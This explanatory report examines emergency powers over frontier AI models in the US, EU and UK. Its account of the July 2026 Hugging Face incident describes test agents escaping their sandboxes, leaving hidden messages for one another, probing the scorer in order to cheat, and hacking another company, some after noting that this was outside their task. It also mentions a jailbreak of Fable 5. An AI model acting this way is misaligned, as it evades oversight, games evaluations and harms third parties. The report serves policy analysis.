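# Emergency powers over frontier AI: shutdown orders, penalties and prices once an incident is declared

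## What is a declared AI emergency, and what tools could be used in one?

A declared AI emergency is a formal finding by an official or a court that harm from an AI system, or an imminent risk of it, meets a test set in law. The finding gives the government powers it does not otherwise have over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An official could order a company to slow a model or switch it off, fine the company for each day it refused, or raise the price of using the model until demand fell. In early December 2026, most of these powers existed only in bills and drafts, or as ideas. However, some laws not written for AI emergencies do apply to AI companies, and in June 2026 the US government used one of them in a way that took two models out of service for every customer.

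### How a model reaches its users, and who can stop it

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer copies the file onto specialised chips in data centres. When a user sends a request, the chips run it through the weights to produce an answer, a step called inference. Users never hold the weights. They reach the model through an account, either in an app or through an interface that lets another company's software send requests. Some of that software runs agents, which are models that work in a loop, use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and carry on without a person approving each step.

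Three kinds of company can directly interrupt a running model. The developer has the most precise controls. It can close one account, cap the rate of requests, remove a capability, assign fewer chips, stop inference altogether or block access to the weights. The cloud provider, which rents chips to the developer, can suspend the rented machines. The data-centre operator, sometimes the same company as the cloud provider, controls the electricity and network cables. These last two have less precise controls. A cloud provider may not know which model runs on which machine, and an operator who cuts the power to a data hall also stops everything else running there. If a model runs in several providers' data centres at once, it stays available until all of them act.

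On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, so it suspended access for all customers, including those the controls did not cover. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

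The other event was OpenAI's shutdown of one of its own research models in July, after agents running on it had broken into another company. According to OpenAI's technical report, by 23 July staff had reported every workload of that model family shut down and had locked the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference for the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down a little-used saved version from the same family that the earlier sweep had missed. This shows that a developer can stop its own model, but even with full control of its systems and strong reason to hurry, OpenAI took nine days from the first containment measures to shut down the last known copy.

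Open-weight models are different because their developers have published the weights. Anyone with enough chips can run a copy, and no company can recall the copies.

### Incidents, near misses and emergencies

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, escapes its limits or shows a serious failure of safeguards. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. A declared emergency is a legal act, separate from the incident itself, and an official may perform it late, wrongly or not at all.

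The first two can be hard to tell apart, as an episode on 20 September 2026 shows. California alleges that an agent in an OpenAI training run escaped its sandbox, the isolated virtual computer meant to contain it, and reached an outside chatbot. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint, mentions no damage from the episode, which would make it a near miss. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. As IBTimes UK points out, this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

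Politicians also use the word "emergency" more loosely. Senator Bernie Sanders said in early December that the country should treat AI development as a national emergency, but a speech like that gives the government no new powers. A legal declaration requires a statute that defines what triggers it, and the bills before Congress set that trigger at different points.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

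Much of the current interest in emergency powers stems from the break-in that led OpenAI to shut down its research model. Hugging Face runs a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. It had switched off the safeguards in customers' versions to see the models' full ability. It had also placed the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access.

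OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July while looking for ways to cheat on a test. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but they found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared internal service, and they reached the internet through the same service. At Hugging Face, they ran their own code on 41 servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

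Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, using AI-assisted monitoring, and was the first to disclose it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system and told users that the company had reported it to law enforcement and did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity inside its own network, which they had no reason at first to connect with Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July, after they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

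On 16 July, even an official with full authority to order a shutdown would not have known whom to send the order to, and the attack had already been over for three days.

Warnings inside OpenAI had come much earlier. In late May, a team there saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the same tests. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline. Engineers closed the holes they could see, wiping the message board without understanding what it was, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but the technical report of the same day used the much weaker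 "could have".

OpenAI published both documents on 26 August. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation with Redwood Research the same day. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the independent one is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway. OpenAI had first described the break-in as a search for test solutions, but METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the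 automated scorer worked.

METR describes the limits of its outside check. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period and the questions, and could redact non-public information, though METR was satisfied that no important redaction went unexplained. METR took no payment, only free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It did not examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans for repair, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what is known about the missed warnings, and for the claim that its current monitoring, had it been running on these tests, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may well be right, but OpenAI had tuned its monitors with hindsight from this incident, so it is weak evidence of how they would perform in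 the next one.

Hugging Face found that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets, apparently related to the tests. On its running page of updates, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the agents' activity the most severe of its kind that it has identified from its models. Neither company describes deaths, injuries or losses on the scale that US bills treat as catastrophic.

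### Orders, penalties and prices

The tools for an emergency fall into three families. They differ in what they act on: the model, the company's management, or the users.

An emergency order is a binding instruction to restrict a model, from slowing its service to shutting it down completely. The clearest US example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's admission. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a duty on developers to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to use that ability. Either provision could be adopted without the other, and the duty is arguably more useful, since an order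 achieves little if the company has never built or tested the switch. The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face incident because, as Tom's Hardware noted, it excludes events that occur in structured testing.

Orders also hurt people who had nothing to do with the harm. Hugging Face had a mild version of this problem in July, when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. Their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. A full shutdown of a leading model would cut off every defender who relied on it.

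Penalties act on the people who run the company. They can punish neglect, such as failing to report an incident, or disobedience once an order exists. The Kill Switch Act sets fines of up to $2 million a day for general violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A fine slows a model only if managers expect to pay it, want to avoid it, and have time to react.

Emergency pricing would act on users by adding a charge to each unit of use, which would rise while the emergency lasts. If the charge made every request five times as expensive, a hospital that depended on the model might pay, while someone using it to draft party invitations would stop. Officials would set the charge and let users decide whether to continue, whereas under an order officials decide how much use to allow and who loses it. Pricing suits a harm that grows with total use, or a shortage of chips.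 It looks much less suited to a case like July's, where the developer was running the agents in its own tests and no customer was paying for them.

### Before, during and after the harm

Governments can act on AI harm at three moments, and the tools for each have a different legal standing.

Preventive rules require developers to test their models, report incidents or submit to audits whether or not anything has gone wrong. The main federal instrument in the United States is a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed in September 2026. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Several states have passed binding laws.

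Liability applies after harm has occurred, and it needs no new statute. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 16 November, four months after the event, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state is seeking an injunction, an order to abate the alleged nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in August. Suits like these can compensate for harm, punish companies and bring documents to light, and an injunction can bind a company's future conduct. But a court needs to hear evidence and argument first, and the agents were active inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half days.

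Powers for use while harm is under way have to work faster than that. After the incident, OpenAI adopted a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No government process is nearly that fast. The June export controls are the closest the United States has come to an emergency order against a frontier model, and they were based on a trade law. In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply.

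The American proposals for AI emergency powers are not law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bipartisan bill on oversight of frontier models, had a new outline dated 19 November but no revised text. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, found no consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law. It lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting among the leading proposals, and adds that some lawmakers want a kill-switch requirement. Emergency pricing is not on the list and remains an idea. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027,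 because it will otherwise lapse and he will have to reintroduce it.

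## What can the United States do under laws already in force?

Congress has never passed a law specifically to let an official switch off a commercial AI model. An administration that wants to stop one has to use a power meant for something else, such as controlling trade or supplying the military. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined whether the executive branch could track and license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models without new legislation. They concluded that it could not, although several statutes could do part of the job. The most relevant ones for an emergency are the export control rules, the main sanctions law and the Defense Production Act.

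### Export controls, sanctions and wartime production

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, control the export of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Commerce usually works from a public list of items that need a licence, but it can also write privately to one company to require a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce can send one without a declared emergency, but it must find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a forbidden use, such as work for the military intelligence services of China or Russia. The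 company must then stop the export or apply for a licence. However, the rules govern what foreigners receive and give Commerce no obvious way to stop an American company from serving Americans.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The government can then block dealings in property in which a foreign person has an interest. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, so an order forbidding a developer to serve named foreign customers would not go much further. But the Act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A model that malfunctioned in a Texas data centre and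 harmed people in Ohio would also be hard to describe as a foreign threat.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to keep the military supplied. It has since widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the Act to order face masks and ventilators. The Act lets the president put certain contracts ahead of others and allocate resources to promote national defence. It also lets him demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act to make developers report on their training runs, security and safety test results.

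That information would help an official identify which company's model was causing harm, but it would not stop the model. In principle, the president could shut a model down very indirectly, by allocating the cloud provider's chips to defence work so that the model had nothing to run on. Critics of Biden's order argued that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues called that objection legally dubious, but they were discussing a reporting rule, and a court might take it more seriously if the government used the Act to remove a product from the market. The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. The 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, so an order today would depend on a later extension.

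Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing to an off switch in the survey. It authorises the seizure or shutdown of electronic "devices" in a national emergency, and these may include computers and servers. Bullock and colleagues rated it unlikely to be used. It would act on machines rather than models, so it would have the same problem as cutting the power to a data hall.

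### The June 2026 order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, especially for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The researchers' report reached the government.

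On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, but not American citizens or lawful permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Commerce does not publish such letters, but Bloomberg obtained this one and published it four days later.

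Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Lutnick cited two legal grounds, a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the rule on military intelligence. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not give the facts behind the warning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

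The letter took effect at once. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter also barred foreign nationals working in the United States.

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the exemption covered only Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

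Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

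Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. If the account is right, the government took a model away from hundreds of millions of people because of an ability they could get elsewhere. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked who did the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, so both sides rely on the same office.

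### Is using a model an export?

The order's main legal weakness is that Commerce treated access to a model as an export of it. Users of Fable 5 receive its answers but not its weights. To cover foreigners in the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to them as an export to their home countries. Giving a foreign engineer the weights would probably qualify. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that ordinary use does not, since Commerce explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as a release.

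Commerce could reply that access to a model can amount to release because of distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy works well for a customer who asks a few questions a day, but less well for a laboratory that sends millions.

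Commerce's record also counts against it. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department concluded that remote access to cloud software is not an export. All three were still on its website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

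In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets for emerging technologies. One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be correct under the regulations, but Lutnick had also relied on the 2018 Act, and the four members had asked about the process in that Act.

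No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers. Commerce could therefore send the same letter to another developer, which would have to decide within hours whether to obey an order that might be unlawful.

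### What a trade law can and cannot do in an emergency

Anthropic obeyed the June order on the day the letter arrived, without a hearing, a declaration or a vote. This is evidence that the government has a means of stopping a frontier model.

But the order was poorly suited to the danger. The concern was that a jailbreak could turn a public model into a hacking tool, and an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied fully and still left the model open to American attackers. The order removed that risk only because the company could not carry it out as written. The same letter would have led to a much narrower restriction at a developer with good identity checks, so Commerce did not fully control how much use it cut off.

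It also cut off defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", and the four members of Congress had to ask what would persuade him to lift it. The two sides eventually negotiated, and Anthropic changed its classifier and made promises that went well beyond the jailbreak, including earlier government access to future models and a large allocation of computing power for government testing. These measures may be sensible, but an official who can keep a product off the market indefinitely is in a strong position to ask for them even if they have nothing to do with the emergency.

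The letter may also have changed how other companies behave. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next laboratory take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. Mayer Brown notes that on the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to.

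A trade law also has little effect when no foreigner is using the model. Commerce could perhaps have barred OpenAI's foreign staff from working with the research model behind the following month's Hugging Face attack, but that would not have stopped the agents.

### The supply-chain dispute

A separate dispute with Anthropic tested the government's power to stop buying a company's products. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The company refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. On 3 March 2026 he made the formal finding under one of them, the Federal Acquisition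 Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the department then ordered all Anthropic products out of its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with conflicting results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the other statute, a defence procurement law that covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She held that Anthropic's open insistence on its contract terms was neither sabotage nor subversion. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that she wrote that officials wanted to "make a public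 example" of Anthropic and had no articulable reason to think it would sabotage its model.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The decision rests on that Act's broader definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to disrupt its use. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. It also rejected the First Amendment claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her objection that a contractor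 must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

This ruling leaves the exclusion in force for defence work. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

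The 2018 Act governs what agencies and their contractors buy. It does not let the government shut a model down, and everyone else could go on using Claude throughout. But the appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for anyone who wants developers to be able to restrict their models in an emergency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates. By that reasoning, a developer that built the off switch required by Lieu's bill might also give the Defense Department a reason to exclude it. Congress could avoid the conflict by writing an exception, or by giving the department control of the switch for military systems.

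### State laws and the White House accord

Three state laws cover frontier AI, but none lets an official order a company to slow or withdraw a deployed model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar disclosure and reporting, and Illinois SB 315 adds outside audits. The states enforce these laws mainly through civil penalties, so a California agency could learn from a developer's report that a model was out of control and have no power under SB 53 to stop it. A governor might try to use general emergency powers, but legislatures wrote those for events such as floods and epidemics.

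The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not create such a power either. A company that ignored it would break a public promise to the president but would not violate any law.

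## What powers do the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have?

The European Union already has a power, written for AI, to take a general-purpose model off the market, which Congress has not passed. The United Kingdom has a general emergency law, and some MPs and peers have tried to add an AI off switch to a cyber security bill. China has added AI to the emergency system it uses for earthquakes and epidemics, but its instructions for AI emergencies are mostly guidance.

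### The European Union's route from suspicion to restriction

The EU's AI Act gives emergency powers over general-purpose models to the European Commission, acting through its AI Office. These powers apply to providers, the companies that put such models on the EU market. The main concern is "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale danger arising from the abilities of the most capable models. The power to restrict a model took effect on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 93*, an AI-risk campaign group's online copy of the law. Developers' duties had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not enforce them during that time.

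A case may begin with the scientific panel, whose 60 independent experts serve two-year terms. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported their appointment on 2 June. The European Commission's text of *Article 90* lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the model's provider. The alert doesn't itself restrict the model, but the Commission can investigate once the AI Office has informed the AI Board, where the member states sit.

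The Commission can also act without an alert. Article 91 allows it to demand a company's documents by a deadline it sets in each request. If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 after consulting the Board. It may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out what "access" can include. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, entry to the systems that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company turn off logs of what the evaluators do. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the rule on logs when it commented on the draft, because a company that watched the tests could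 adapt the model's behaviour to them. Employee-level access would be essential for a model with no customers, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

Article 93 lets the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined. The article requires an evaluation showing "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission requests risk reduction, but sets no such condition for a recall. Read literally, this lets the Commission impose the harsher measure on less evidence. A company would contest that reading in court, and a cautious Commission would probably evaluate the model first.

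Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This is a formal version of the American bargaining over Fable 5, but it is narrower because the binding promises must concern the systemic risk.

### How fast the Commission could move

The Act sets no timetable for these steps. The Commission chooses the deadlines and can skip the dialogue, so in principle it could go from suspicion to a request within days. The evaluation will probably take the longest, since METR needed six days at OpenAI to study a single incident, even with the company's cooperation.

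In urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission issue an interim order, which can keep a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find prima facie (on a first look at the evidence) that the company has infringed the Act. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but Article 5 sets no such period for an interim order. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

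The need for an infringement could hinder the Commission if a model did great harm even though its developer had followed every rule. The Commission would then have to find a duty that the company appeared to have broken, and it probably could, because the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad.

The legal basis of the interim power is less secure. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Articles 90 to 93 do not mention interim orders. A company could therefore argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the EU's legislators did not grant, and the EU courts would have to decide.

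The powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model also do not apply to models used only inside the company that developed them, because these powers concern a model's availability on the market. The Commission might try to use its power to demand risk reduction instead, but the Act probably does not cover a model used only for internal research in another country.

So far the Commission has prepared by appointing the panel and writing the procedural rules. The Commission says the panel's core tasks include warning the AI Office of systemic risks. There is no public sign that the Commission has ordered any company to restrict a model.

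### The British attempt to add an off switch

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its closest step towards an AI emergency power is a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update 2018 rules on protecting the computer systems behind essential services. Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled the amendment with 11 other MPs, including two Conservatives. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, also backed it.

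UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The powers would have existed only once ministers had made those regulations.

To use the powers, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an essential computer network was compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so much would depend on the minister's judgement.

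The AI system also had to be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services. Control AI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the amendment would help if the government believed someone was developing super-intelligent AI on British soil. The wording does not fit that case well, because a model still in development may have no outside users, and the minister could not act until the model had helped to compromise a network.

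The regulations would require data-centre operators to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure line for the minister's instructions and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator could not restart until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to stop it happening again. Breaking these rules would be a crime. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence, or might be about to, officials could themselves close the premises and turn off the systems.

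Officials who took direct action would have had to give the operator written reasons and tell it of its right to go to the High Court. The court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, or ordered compensation. The amendment gave this right only against the officials' direct action, not against the minister's original instruction to shut down, so an operator that obeyed the instruction would probably have needed an ordinary judicial review to challenge it. The minister would also have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House.

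The Commons debated the bill on 16 June 2026. Valerie Vaz MP (2026) recorded on her website that MPs voted on three amendments, none of them Sobel's, and rejected them all. The bill went to the Lords without Sobel's amendment. In early September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the Lords. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported that he called it a "vital safety net", and that Sobel was planning a separate bill to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

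The government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Sobel's amendment was about data centres in Britain, which a British minister could turn off, so the objection applies only to models running abroad, such as in Virginia. A stronger argument would have been that the switch would seldom be useful because Britain depends so heavily on American models and cloud companies. Critics quoted in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* wanted the country to reduce that dependence as well.

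On 19 October, UK ministers tabled an amendment to help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details would come later, in regulations and a consultation with industry. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, describes the new clause as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspection could help officials understand an emergency, but would not give them the power to end it. The bill was still before Parliament in late October.

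### What British ministers could use instead

Part 4 of the bill would let the Secretary of State issue directions on national security grounds, as a minister explained in Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. These directions would bind organisations the bill regulates, including large data centres. It is less clear whether they would bind an AI developer. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services covered. They wanted to find out whether the bill already included generative AI, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

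The government has also proposed widening Part 4. By early October it had put forward 64 amendments, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, and some of them would create a regime for high-risk technology suppliers. Ministers could use this regime to keep a company they distrust out of essential services, much as the American designation of Anthropic keeps that company out of defence work.

Part 4 differs from Sobel's plan mainly in the preparation required. Sobel would have made operators install the equipment and practise. According to written evidence published by UK Parliament, the bill had an "inadequate framework for safe shutdown of compromised AI systems". A minister might issue a direction to a data centre that had never tried to isolate one customer's model. The arrangements for telling Parliament are also looser. Ministers first told MPs that Parliament could scrutinise every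 direction, but a letter of 19 February, read out by an MP and recorded in Hansard, made publication the default, with exceptions for national security.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is already law and goes much further. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security in the UK. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to energy, communications, transport or health services, so an AI system that was disabling the power grid would almost certainly qualify. The government can then make emergency regulations that do nearly anything an Act of Parliament can, including allowing property to be taken or destroyed. If waiting for the King's formal approval would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make the regulations alone. They end after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament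 approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones.

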